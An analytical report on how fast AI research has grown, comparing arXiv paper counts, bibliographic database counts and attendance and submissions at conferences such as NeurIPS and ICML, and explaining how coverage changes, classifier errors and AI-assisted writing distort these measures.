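| 2010–2015 | 22–43% | 1.9–3.5 years | Same |
| 2015–2020 | 45% | 1.9 years | AI Index, seven categories |
| 2020–2025 | 27–33% | 2.4–2.9 years | AI Index to MoClaw; lower figure for all AI categories, higher for cs.LG |
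| 2024–2026 | 40% | 2.1 years | All subjects on arXiv, September to September |

The first two rows are estimates that assume one break, and the 2010–2015 range is wide because it depends on when the break came. The fourth row mixes two sources that may treat cross-listings differently. Even so, the number of AI papers on arXiv clearly grew much faster in the late 2010s than in the 2000s, though it is uncertain how much of that growth came from new research.

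### Researchers who moved to arXiv

Machine learning researchers adopted arXiv during these same years. Before that, many posted their papers on personal web pages or published them only in conference proceedings.

This rise in coverage can greatly increase the count. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers in a year and its output grows by 11 percent a year, while the share posted on arXiv rises from 10 to 80 percent over eight years. Output slightly more than doubles, to 23,045 papers. The arXiv count rises from 1,000 to 18,436, which is 44 percent a year, or a doubling time of just under 23 months. An ordinary field whose researchers took up arXiv could therefore show the same doubling time that Krenn and colleagues report, with no change in research effort.

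Klinger and colleagues compared AI with everything else on arXiv. They found the terms that were unusually common in four core AI categories, then searched the rest of arXiv for papers that used those terms heavily. This also catches applications of AI in fields such as biology. By the first half of 2020, AI made up 20 percent of all new papers on arXiv. Other subjects had grown steadily since the 1990s, while AI's growth was recent and very rapid, with 60 percent of its papers dating from after 2018. A general rise in arXiv's popularity would have lifted the other subjects too, so it can't explain AI's growing share. But the comparison can't separate growth in machine learning research from late adoption of arXiv, because physicists had been posting their papers there since the 1990s and machine learning researchers had not.

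Klinger and colleagues justify using arXiv as a source by citing their own earlier work, which found that most papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are on arXiv, and that deep learning papers on arXiv come from much the same places as peer-reviewed AI papers. This supports using arXiv to study who does AI research and on what topics. Measuring growth, however, also requires coverage to be stable over time, and a source that was representative in 2018 could have missed nearly all papers in 2008.

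In *On the Popularity of arXiv.org Within Computer Science* (2017), Charles Sutton and Linan Gong matched published papers against arXiv. At the most selective computer science conferences, the share of papers with a version on arXiv rose from 1 percent to 23 percent in ten years. That rise alone would have made arXiv counts for computer science grow by 37 percent a year. In machine learning, the share was over 60 percent by 2017. If it started from a similarly low level, most of the growth in machine learning's arXiv count before 2017 could have come from a larger share of papers being posted, rather than from more papers being written.

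The same figures limit how much of the later growth migration to arXiv can explain, because coverage can't exceed 100 percent. If 60 percent of machine learning papers were on arXiv in 2017, later increases in coverage could multiply the count by at most 1.67. The count grew 45 percent a year between 2017 and 2020, roughly tripling, so output would have grown at least 1.8-fold, or 22 percent a year. That is twice the growth rate in the example above and more than four times that of science as a whole. This minimum is somewhat uncertain, since papers at lesser conferences were probably less likely to be on arXiv in 2017 and had more room to catch up.

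arXiv also contains many papers that never reach a major conference. A study by a Japanese government research agency, JST CRDS (2024), gathered 427,846 arXiv papers from 25 categories since 2010, against 200,663 papers from 30 main AI conferences. The categories are broader than AI, so the two numbers are not a measure of coverage. But they are a reminder that authors post rejected papers, workshop papers and technical reports as well. If this became more common as arXiv caught on, papers per researcher would also have risen on arXiv without any extra research.

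arXiv is therefore good evidence that AI research was growing fast in the late 2010s and poor evidence about how fast it was growing before. The low counts of the 2000s come from a time when most machine learning researchers did not use the site, and the slow growth of those counts reveals little about the field. Showing that research effort sped up would take a source whose coverage was already high in 2000. Databases of published papers come closer to this, although they have gaps of their own.

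### The surge in submissions since 2024

AI-assisted writing has made arXiv counts a worse measure of effort, although it was once reasonable to expect them to improve as coverage approached its ceiling. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, gives submissions on all subjects for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. Submissions grew 9.6 percent a year over the first eight years and 40 percent a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the actual number was 63 percent higher.

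The number of scientists did not grow that much in two years. Boboris writes that there used to be a practical limit on how quickly anyone could produce papers, and that AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. The increase is largest in AI itself. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, writes that cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the same two years, or at least 145 percent a year, doubling about every nine months. Other categories roughly doubled, according to the Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026). 闻乐 also relays arXiv's complaints about "thin" papers, which have little content, and "salami" papers, which split one piece of work into several.

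It is less clear how much more each researcher produces. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an analysis of arXiv papers and abstracts, found that output per author has risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but mostly because teams have become larger. If two researchers who used to write one paper each now both sign both papers, their output per author doubles even though they write no more papers. The analysis also found that papers do not seem to contain more results than before, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. Larger teams can't explain a doubling of the total number of papers, though. Either more people are submitting or the same people are submitting more often. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author at open repositories generally.

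arXiv has responded by changing what it accepts, which affects the counts in the other direction. In late 2025 it began to enforce its rules on computer science review articles and opinion pieces more strictly. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. By July 2026, as CERN Courier (2026) reports, authors who submitted unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, risked a year's suspension. Then on October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, in every subject, with rejected papers counting towards the limit.

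The cap has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September. One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. One month is also too short to judge the rule, since some authors will have encountered it only after submitting their second paper.

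Paper counts are a less reliable measure of research effort now that papers per researcher no longer changes slowly, because the count can't separate a rise in output per researcher from a rise in the number of researchers. Some of the extra papers are padding. Others report real work, much of it done by AI systems, so research output has grown but researcher-years have not. In both cases, a trend line that runs through 2026 will exaggerate recent growth in effort, and could make an acceleration that happened in the 2020s look as if it began soon after 2012. A test for a break during the deep learning transition is more reliable if its data end in 2022, before AI tools came into wide use.

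## Papers in bibliographic databases

Bibliographic databases record published papers, including those never posted as preprints, and they cover decades in which few machine learning researchers used arXiv. Most counts of AI papers come from three of them. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, consists mainly of peer-reviewed work from over 22,800 journals and other titles. Web of Science lists the papers in a defined set of journals and conference proceedings. OpenAlex is an open catalogue that also includes preprints.

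These databases avoid the worst fault of the early arXiv counts, but their coverage also changes. Elsevier keeps adding records to Scopus for past years, so the count of papers from 2005 can be higher today than it was in 2010. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) report in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* that Elsevier's staff consider the data most reliable for papers published after 1995.

Counting AI papers in these databases also requires deciding which papers are about AI, since authors do not choose a category as they do on arXiv. Elsevier started from about 800 search terms, each graded as core, medium or weak. A paper scores 5 points for each core term, 3 for each medium term and 1 for each weak term, and Elsevier divides the total by the length of the title and abstract. A classifier then combines this score with other information, such as whether the journal belongs to computer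 science. Some records have a title but no abstract, which leaves the classifier with much less text. If abstracts become more common in a database, the count of AI papers rises even if the amount of AI research does not.

Databases also define AI differently. Microsoft Academic Graph, another large index, classified computer vision, speech recognition and language processing as fields separate from AI, so a count of its "AI" papers would leave out the areas where deep learning first succeeded.

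### Two decades of AI papers in Scopus

Davidson reviewed several estimates of how fast AI research has grown and preferred 11.4 percent a year, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. The figure comes from the report by Perrault and colleagues, which uses Scopus. At that rate, the number of papers doubles every 6.4 years and grows 8.7-fold in 20 years.

The highlights of the same report put the growth in AI papers between 1998 and 2018 much lower, at "more than 300%". That is a little over fourfold, or about 7.2 percent a year. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because an increase of 770 percent is also more than 300 percent, but that would be an unusual way to describe it.

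The report also gives AI's share of all papers in Scopus, which tripled over the same 20 years, from less than 1 percent to 3 percent of journal articles and from about 3 to 9 percent of conference papers. If AI papers had only quadrupled, the scientific literature would have grown by a third in 20 years, or 1.4 percent a year. It has grown much faster than that. If the literature grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, a tripled share implies that AI papers grew by 10 to 11 percent a year. The 11.4 percent figure is therefore believable, and the "300%" may come from confusing the number of AI papers with their share.

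AI's share of papers is also less vulnerable than the raw count to the expansion of Scopus, because adding journals from every field in equal proportion raises the number of AI papers but not their share. A tripling of the share in 20 years means that AI grew about 5.6 percent a year faster than the rest of the literature. A database can still distort the share by adding computer science conference proceedings faster than medical journals.

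However, an average over 1998–2018 cannot show whether growth changed with the deep learning transition, because it combines the years before and after. Growth of 9 percent a year until 2012 and 17 percent afterwards gives almost the same 20-year average as steady growth of 11.4 percent, and so does growth of 14 percent until 2012 and less than 6 percent afterwards.

Part of the growth also had little to do with AI in particular. Papers from China rose from 10 percent of the world's AI papers in 2000 to 28 percent in 2018. If the total grew by 11.4 percent a year, China's papers grew by about 18 percent a year and those from the rest of the world by about 10 percent. These rates are approximate because a paper with authors in several regions counts once for each region. China was expanding its research in many fields during those years and would probably have published many more AI papers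 even without deep learning.

AI papers on arXiv grew much faster. Perrault and colleagues report that they increased more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, or about 40 percent a year, but warn that this does not reflect the actual growth in papers on the subject. Growth in peer-reviewed papers could also have sped up in those years, but it could not have stayed close to 40 percent a year for long without pushing the 20-year average well above 11.4 percent.

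### The count since 2013

In the newest edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI counts roughly 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. That is growth of 8.8 percent a year, with a doubling time of 8.2 years. Growth in 2024 was only 6.3 percent. The 8.8 percent rate is lower than the earlier 11.4 percent, so growth appears to have slowed while deep learning was taking over.

That comparison is unreliable because the two editions count different sets of papers. The 2019 edition used Scopus and counted AI papers in every field. The 2026 edition uses OpenAlex and counts only English-language papers within computer science. Its classifier matches titles and abstracts against a list of 15,000 computing topics, including recent ones such as large language models and prompt engineering, and then adds the broader areas those topics belong to. The scope had also changed after the first AI Index,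 in 2017, which counted only AI papers within computer science. The next two editions counted AI papers in every field.

Within the 2026 edition, the definition is the same for every year, but the series starts in 2013, too late to show a break.

The number of papers in OpenAlex classified as AI rose 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, which limits how fast AI research, as the classifier defines it, can have grown over that period. The number of AI papers on arXiv grew much faster, rising more than sixfold in the five years after 2015. Some of the growth in OpenAlex also reflects arXiv, since about 62,500 of the items it records for 2024 are in repositories such as arXiv. Conference papers, once the main form of publication in the field, rose from about 37,000 in 2013, or 36.6 percent of the total, to about 62,000 in 2024. That is growth of 4.7 percent a year, no faster than science as a whole.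 The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since a recent paper may appear in OpenAlex as a preprint before the database links it to a conference.

The weak growth recorded for 2024 deserves little weight. Growth averaged about 9 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, and the 2024 figure would also be 9 percent if OpenAlex had not yet recorded just 2.5 percent of that year's papers.

### Evidence for a later break

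In *From inference to prediction*, a study of machine learning across all of science, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) make the most direct claim of a break in the trend. They searched OpenAlex for papers from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 machine learning terms in the title or abstract, and found 4,945,090. They describe steady growth until about 2015, followed by exponential acceleration.

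They base this description on an ordinary plot of absolute numbers, and do not estimate a growth rate for each period or test for a break. A 2020 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supplied the first 186 terms of their list. Méndez Isla and colleagues report that it found a sustained acceleration since the mid-2000s. The two studies use related vocabularies but date the take-off about ten years apart, and the one with more recent data gives the later date, a pattern that steady exponential growth would also produce.

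Two other findings are better evidence. Machine learning's share of the literature jumped in 2015, most strongly in the physical sciences, which in OpenAlex include computer science and engineering. General growth in OpenAlex can't explain this, because it would not by itself raise machine learning's share. The OECD study also puts growth since 2015 at 23 percent a year. That is compatible with the Scopus average, since growth of 9.5 percent a year from 1998 to 2015 and 23 percent for the next three years would average 11.4 percent. But the papers counted in Stanford HAI's AI Index can't have grown that fast, because five years at 23 percent would have multiplied them by 2.8, more than their entire increase between 2013 and 2024. If both figures are right, much of the faster growth must have been in papers that the AI Index leaves out.

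The counts depend heavily on the choice of search terms. Logistic regression, a statistical method that medical researchers have used for decades, is the most common term in the corpus of Méndez Isla and colleagues and appears in 11 percent of the papers. Linear regression appears in 7 percent, and some papers contain both terms. The researchers include both deliberately, as foundations of machine learning, but few people would call an ordinary medical study AI research because it uses a regression. The list also contains recent terms such as ChatGPT and vision transformers. If it covers the vocabulary of 2020 better than that of 1990, the early counts are too low. Because some terms have other meanings, the researchers had to exclude "neural network" in neuroscience and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is the name of a liver enzyme.

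The data for 2002 contain a false spike, which Méndez Isla and colleagues trace to reindexing by Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and to a backlog of 1990s conference proceedings that entered the record that year. The spike has little effect on the trend before 2015 because it falls almost exactly in the middle of the period. If papers from the 1990s are dated 2002, the counts for the 1990s are too low, which makes growth before 2015 look faster than it was. This would tend to hide a later acceleration.

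In *DeepDiveAI*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) assembled a second large dataset, of 4,426,296 AI-related papers from the field's founding in 1956 to 2023. They drew on a database of over 92 million papers, patents and other records. They trained a first classifier on 22,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and 22,000 papers from fields such as agriculture, nursing and dentistry, and it selected 9.5 million candidates. They then used a large language model to label a random tenth of these and trained a second, more accurate classifier on the labels, which rejected more than half of the candidates.

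Zhou and colleagues report that the number of papers rose markedly in the 2000s and peaked around 2020. The number of authors began to climb around 2005 and rose more steeply from 2010. These dates come from ordinary plots, like those of Méndez Isla and colleagues. Both increases began before 2015, which fits a speed-up that began before deep learning at least as well as one that deep learning caused.

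The test results also raise doubts about using the dataset to measure growth. Experts judged 1,963 papers from computing journals by hand. The second classifier accepted 99 percent of the AI papers, but also 63 percent of the others. The first classifier found only 82 percent of the AI papers, and the second cannot recover the rest because it is applied only to papers the first selected.

Errors of this size can make a real change in AI research look much smaller than it was. Suppose the two classifiers together accept 80 percent of AI papers and half of the other papers in computer science. If AI makes up 20 of every 100 papers, they select 56. If AI's share then doubles to 40 of every 100, they select 62, an increase of only 11 percent. The classifier may also miss work on expert systems and other older kinds of AI, because its training papers came from machine learning conferences, one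 of which began only in 2013.

### How deep learning could grow without the field growing faster

Deep learning research grew explosively after 2012, which partly explains the impression that AI research as a whole did too. But a small part of a field can grow extremely fast without changing the field's overall growth. In the invented example below, the field grows by 11 percent a year and deep learning by 60 percent.

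| Year | All papers | Deep learning | Share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 2015 | 16,851 | 1,049 | 6% | 15,802 |
| 2018 | 23,045 | 4,295 | 19% | 18,750 |
| 2020 | 28,394 | 10,995 | 39% | 17,399 |

The number of deep learning papers increased 110-fold in ten years, but the total number of machine learning papers grew at a constant percentage rate. Papers on other methods grew by nearly 10 percent a year until 2015, more slowly until 2018, and then declined. This is what we would expect if researchers switched methods and few new people entered the field.

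If deep learning had instead attracted newcomers, the rest of the field would have kept growing by 11 percent a year. The total would then have grown by 12 percent a year from 2010 to 2015 and by 17 percent from 2015 to 2020. Even in this case, growth would hardly have accelerated before 2015, because deep learning was still too small to affect the total much. A break that started with the ImageNet result in 2012 could easily look like a break in 2015 or later.

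Publication data show a rapid rise, but also an earlier history that complicates it. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) wanted to find deep learning papers without relying on experts to choose the search terms. They trained Word2Vec, a language model that places terms used in similar contexts close together, on 197,439 arXiv abstracts. They then searched Web of Science for 30 frequent terms from the cluster around "deep learning" and found 260,459 papers from 1990 to 2018.

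The number of these papers was growing by about 10 percent a year around 2005. The growth rate fell around 2010, then recovered and reached 20 percent a year by 2018. Bianchini and colleagues interpret this as a double boom, in which early hopes for a technology fade and a second wave follows once people have solved the practical problems. Because of the dip around 2010, the acceleration looks larger when the late 2010s are compared with the years just before 2012 than when they are compared with 2005, although the growth rate doubled even from 2005.

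Most of these papers are about neural networks in general. A search for "deep learning" alone finds 15,085 of them, and adding "neural network" raises the number to 219,782. Neural networks already had a large literature before the term "deep learning" was applied to them, and some of the later growth in "deep learning" papers is probably due to longtime neural network researchers relabelling their work.

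The study also provides a rare comparison of the same subject on arXiv and in Web of Science. Deep learning papers went through the same ups and downs in both, but their growth rates were about five times higher on arXiv. This is further evidence that arXiv overstates the field's growth, though Web of Science may also understate it by missing papers that appear only at newer conferences or online.

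In 2018, these papers made up 2.6 percent of Web of Science's "Technology" area, which includes computer science and engineering, so growth of 20 percent a year would add only about half a percentage point to the growth of the whole area. Deep learning was a much larger part of AI than of technology as a whole, and its share rose quickly. Zhou and colleagues collected author-supplied keywords from 2016 to 2023, and "deep learning" appears among them 107,095 times, almost as often as "machine learning" (109,311).

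Méndez Isla and colleagues show that fuzzy logic, genetic algorithms and data mining were a smaller part of machine learning in 2016–2025 than in 1990–2015, and that the shares of both kinds of regression have fallen since 2016. These declines don't show whether researchers switched to deep learning or newcomers arrived, because the other methods' shares would have fallen in either case as deep learning grew faster.

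The study comes closer to an answer by comparing growth rates. It reports that regression now grows more slowly than the literature as a whole in the health and social sciences, which would suggest that researchers there are replacing it. However, it compares growth in a method's share of machine learning papers with growth in the number of papers in the wider field. If a method's papers increase by 15 percent a year along with the rest of machine learning, its share stays constant, so the measure records zero growth and the method appears to lag behind a literature growing at 5 percent. The result therefore confirms a change of methods but doesn't show how many researchers switched.

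### Work on AI and work that uses AI

A computer scientist who designs a new kind of neural network and a radiologist who uses an existing one to read scans may both publish "AI papers", but only the first is trying to improve AI. The radiologist's paper usually adds to medical research. Counts that include both kinds of paper overstate the effort going into improving AI, and the error grows as more fields adopt the methods.

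Of the papers that Méndez Isla and colleagues collected, 28 percent belong to computer science, 23 percent to engineering and 15 percent to medicine. These papers still make up only 3 percent of all papers in medicine, compared with 15 percent in computer science. The study cites other work showing that the number of AI-related papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, increased 36-fold between 2000 and 2022, and that the number of machine learning papers in engineering grew by 24.3 percent a year. It also cites a classification of AI papers by purpose, in which papers using AI as a tool outnumber the other types across the sciences.

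Applications were the fastest-growing part of deep learning too. Bianchini and colleagues found that from 2017 to 2018 the number of deep learning papers grew by 47 percent in the life sciences, 42 percent in the physical sciences and about 18 percent in technology. They also found that the share of the life science papers published in journals that Web of Science classifies partly as computer science fell from about 70 percent in 1990 to about 20 percent in 2018, as biologists moved most of this work from journals shared with computer scientists to their own.

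Scope explains a good deal of the disagreement between the counts.

| What is counted | Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI within computer science, OpenAlex (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| AI in all fields, Scopus (Perrault and colleagues, cited by Davidson) | 1998–2018 | 11.4% | 6.4 years |
| AI-related medical papers, PubMed (cited by Méndez Isla and colleagues) | 2000–2022 | 17.7% | 4.3 years |
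| Neural networks in all fields, Web of Science (Bianchini and colleagues) | around 2018 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| AI in scientific publications, OECD (cited by Méndez Isla and colleagues) | since 2015 | 23% | 3.3 years |

The counts cover different periods, so part of the difference in their growth rates could reflect faster growth in recent years. But the only count restricted to computer science covers recent years and grows most slowly, while the medical count starts in 2000 and still grows quickly.

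Counting papers on methods and applications together can also make the total accelerate when each grows at a constant rate. Suppose that in 2000 a field publishes 90 papers on methods, growing by 8 percent a year, and 10 on applications, growing by 20 percent. The total grows by 9.2 percent in the first year, by 10.9 percent a year around 2010 and by 13.7 percent around 2020, only because applications become a larger share of it. A search that covers every science, like the one by Méndez Isla and colleagues, is especially likely to produce this effect. It would appear on a logarithmic plot as a gradual upward curve rather than a sharp bend in a particular year.

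Restricting the count to computer science removes many applications, but the remaining growth is still hard to interpret. Stanford HAI finds that AI made up 40.9 percent of computer science papers in 2024, which implies about 630,000 computer science papers in total. If the discipline had grown by 5.5 percent a year since 2013, like the physical and technical sciences overall, it would have produced about 350,000 papers in 2013, and AI's share would have been 29 percent. AI would then account for more than half of the discipline's growth over the period, while the rest of computer science grew by under 4 percent a year. Some of the shift toward AI is new work on AI, and some comes from specialists in databases, networks or security who now use machine learning on problems they were already studying. The two are hard to separate with a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts.

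## Attendance at NeurIPS, ICML and other AI conferences

Conference organisers count people, so attendance figures don't depend on a database's coverage or on what a classifier labels as AI. They also show some of the sharpest growth of the 2010s. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 101,120 attendees at the conferences it tracks. NeurIPS, founded in 1987, had 26,380 of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 11,040, the computer vision conference CVPR 9,380, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 8,000. Stanford's series starts in 2010, so it covers only two or three years before deep learning attracted wide attention.

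### A bend around 2013

NeurIPS (2025) lists its attendance for every year since 2010 in a fact sheet.

| Year | Attendance | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | 1,452 | +7% |
| 2012 | 1,676 | +15% |
| 2013 | 1,994 | +19% |
| 2014 | 2,581 | +29% |
| 2015 | 3,852 | +49% |
| 2016 | 5,231 | +36% |
| 2017 | 8,008 | +53% |
| 2018 | 8,648 | +8% |
| 2019 | 13,000 | +50% |
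| 2020 (online) | 22,823 | +76% |
| 2021 (online) | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | 16,382 | +6% |
| 2024 | 19,756 | +21% |
| 2025 | 26,382 | +34% |

NeurIPS attendance grew at a faster rate each year from 2011 to 2015. A change of city can affect attendance, but the conference twice met in the same place two years in a row. Attendance rose by 19 percent between the 2012 and 2013 meetings at Lake Tahoe, and by 49 percent between the 2014 and 2015 meetings in Montreal.

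Two joined lines fitted to the logarithms of the 2010–2019 figures meet in 2013, with growth of 15 percent a year before and 37 percent after. The 95 percent intervals, 7 to 22 percent and 33 to 41 percent, do not overlap. With the break fixed in advance at 2012, *F* is about 19, well above the 12.2 needed for significance at the 1 percent level with ten data points. But in Linden's simulations, series that short gave unreliable results. The intervals also don't account for autocorrelation or for the search for the best break year.

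Attendance counts are not exact. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) reported that attendance had risen by 2,000 that year, while the fact sheet implies a rise of almost 2,800. A discrepancy of almost 800 can distort the growth rate for a single year, but it has little effect on the trend over a decade.

The fact sheet has no figures for the 1990s or 2000s, so growth in either decade can't be calculated from it. But average growth from the first conference in 1987 until 2010 must have been much slower than the 36 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, because at that rate only about one person would have attended in 1987. If 100 people came, attendance grew by an average of 12 percent a year until 2010, and if 300 came, by 7 percent. Attendance could have stagnated for one decade and grown faster in another.

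| NeurIPS attendance | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2010, if at least 100 people came in 1987 | at most 12% | at least 6.1 years |
| 2010–2015 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2015–2019 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 2019–2025, including online | 13% | 5.9 years |
| 2019–2025, in person only | 11% | 6.4 years |

Other AI conferences grew more slowly than NeurIPS. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, which uses AI Index data, finds that attendance at six of the seven largest conferences grew by 21 percent a year between 2011 and 2018, to 27,396. NeurIPS, one of the six, grew by 29 percent a year, which implies about 18 percent for the other five. In *What Size Should NeurIPS Be?*, the machine learning researcher Irpan (2019) argues that people attend conferences mainly to meet each other, so anyone who can go to only one will pick the one that everybody else is going to. Some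 of the growth at NeurIPS may therefore have come from people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and its figures alone exaggerate how fast the audience for AI research was growing.

### The crowds of the 1980s

*The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports that about 5,100 people attended the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), at the height of the expert-systems boom. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) drew about as many in the same period. NeurIPS did not reach that size until 2016.

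The six large conferences in the AI Impacts calculation had about 7,300 attendees combined in 2011, only 43 percent more than AAAI alone had in 1986. AAAI drew 6,290 people in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so its attendance has grown by about half a percent a year since 1986. IJCAI drew 2,370, less than half its mid-1980s attendance.

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to a low around 1999 and grew steeply after 2013, so it did not follow a single exponential. The growth rate depends on the starting year, because attendance grew rapidly from the 1999 low but hardly rose above the 1986 peak until the 2010s. The longer record makes the growth after 2013 look more unusual for its time, but it also includes the 1980s boom, which did not last.

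Submissions also rose quickly in that boom. AAAI-86 received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984 (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). This growth of about 41 percent a year was similar to that of AI papers on arXiv in the late 2010s. Attendance started to fall soon afterwards, so even a few years of very fast growth are weak evidence that a field's growth rate has permanently risen.

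But researchers made up a much smaller share of the audience in 1986 than they do today. Kehler and colleagues accepted 187 papers, so AAAI-86 had 27 attendees per paper, compared with about four at NeurIPS in 2025, counting papers in all its tracks. (Papers now tend to have more authors, which explains some of the difference.) At AAAI-86, 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet. Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues (1985), in *AAAI-86*, describe a new format meant to address complaints that the technical sessions had become too large for informal discussion and "too arcane to be relevant". Kehler and colleagues added talks for non-specialists. Many of those who stopped coming after 1986 had probably been there to buy, sell or learn about expert systems.

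### Online audiences and full venues

Attendance figures since 2020 are hard to compare with earlier ones. When NeurIPS moved online that year, people no longer had to travel or compete for limited places, and attendance rose by 76 percent. Stanford HAI gives the same explanation for a spike at ICML in 2021, and notes that organisers struggle to measure attendance at virtual conferences.

In-person attendance at NeurIPS was 9,835 in 2022, about a quarter lower than in 2019, and another 5,555 people registered online (NeurIPS, 2024). In-person attendance rose to 13,307 in 2023, 16,777 in 2024 and about 25,000 in 2025. That is growth of 36 percent a year since 2022, the same rate as between 2015 and 2019, although some of it was recovery from the pandemic. Total attendance grew more slowly because online attendance shrank. The 2025 figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online attendance add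 up to 27,329, which is 947 more than the official total, perhaps because some people registered twice or because the San Diego figure is rounded.

Limited space also held attendance down in some years. AIhub's *neurips continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) describes a 2019 ticket lottery in which over 13,000 people received places and many others remained on a waitlist. NeurIPS used a lottery again in 2024, and according to its fact sheet, in-person registration would otherwise have risen by more than 27 percent. The 8 percent growth in 2018, between two years of growth above 50 percent, may also have more to do with space than with demand. Space limits make growth look slower, so they can't explain the acceleration around 2013, but they do make the later growth rate a poor measure of demand. Attendance can also jump when organisers book a larger venue.

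ICML's recent figures are even more erratic. ICML (2026) reports 7,103 attendees in 2022, 7,921 in 2023, 9,095 in 2024 and somewhat over 8,000 in 2025. In July 2026, 20,456 people registered to attend in person in Seoul and 2,333 online, more than twice the 2025 total, and in-person registration sold out for the first time. The number of machine learning researchers can't have more than doubled in a year, so the jump must largely reflect more of them deciding to go, along with visitors who are not researchers.

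Registration counts may also include people who did not attend the main conference. ICML (2026) states that authors who do not travel to Seoul need at least one virtual registration to publish their paper, so some online registrants may have paid only to publish. Workshops, which are smaller meetings on separate days, had their own registration limit, so people could attend them without attending the main conference.

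NeurIPS has split its 2026 conference, which opens on December 6, between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. It guarantees one place for each accepted paper in the core tracks, reserves places for contributions to workshops and some other events, and offers the rest to the public first come, first served (NeurIPS, 2026). Attendance now depends partly on how many papers the conference accepts. After going through the waitlists for Sydney and Atlanta, NeurIPS reopened public registration there, so neither site was full at that point (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, and attributes the differences in acceptance rates between the three sites partly to the number of rooms (NeurIPS, 2026).

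Adding conferences together also counts some people more than once, since someone who attends NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the same year is counted three times. ICLR began in 2013, and by 2025 it was the second-largest conference in the AI Index, with 11,040 attendees. Some of them would otherwise have gone to another conference or stayed at home, but many regularly attend NeurIPS and now go to ICLR as well. If 10,000 people go from an average of 1.2 conferences a year to 1.8, combined attendance rises from 12,000 to 18,000 even though the number of people is unchanged.

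The totals also cover different sets of conferences. AI Impacts had 2018 figures for 12 conferences, which totaled 32,150 attendees. Stanford HAI's 2025 total covers 17, including the robotics conference IROS, for which AI Impacts had no 2018 figure. Excluding IROS, the totals imply growth of about 16 percent a year, but the true rate is probably lower because the 2025 total still includes more conferences. Growth across AI conferences therefore seems to have slowed from 21 percent a year in 2011–2018, even though the 2025 total includes online attendees.

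### Papers submitted and accepted

Submissions are closer to research than tickets are, and the size of the hall does not limit them.

| Year | NeurIPS submitted | NeurIPS accepted | ICML submitted | ICML accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | about 12,300 | – | 6,538 | 1,828 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,037 | 9,653 | 2,944 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| 2026 | – | – | 23,918 | 6,352 |

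The NeurIPS figures are for the main track. The 2020 count comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2023 count is an estimate based on the 502 papers that the organisers flagged for ethics review. These were 3.77 percent of all submissions, which implies a total of about 13,300, including 987 to a separate datasets and benchmarks track. The ICML figures come from the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. For 2026, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026) gives the same number of accepted papers as the article and reports that submissions doubled.

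NeurIPS submissions grew by about 9 percent a year between 2020 and 2023, then by 27 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2025. Growth averaged 18 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, a rate that doubles submissions every 4.2 years. ICML submissions grew faster, by 54 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, which doubles them every 1.6 years. They almost doubled in 2026 alone. Accepted ICML papers grew by 51 percent a year, nearly as fast as submissions, because the conference accepted between 26 and 31 percent of submissions each year.

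NeurIPS submissions probably rose sharply again in 2026. *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), by the European AI research network ELLIS, reports 9,112 accepted items across all tracks, up from 6,233 the year before. If the main track grew in proportion and its acceptance rate did not change, it received roughly 31,500 papers.

Attendance can grow at a very different rate from submissions, so attendance alone can be a misleading measure of interest in machine learning research. Between 2023 and 2025, submissions to ICML rose by 85 percent while attendance hardly changed. Over the same period, submissions to NeurIPS rose by about 75 percent and in-person attendance by 88 percent.

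Submission counts can also exaggerate the growth of research. About three-quarters of papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML are rejected, and authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it counts again. If the acceptance rate is always 25 percent and authors keep trying until they succeed, each paper is submitted four times on average. If they give up after two attempts, the average is 1.75. Greater persistence could therefore more than double submissions without any additional research. AI-assisted writing has probably also added to the most recent growth.

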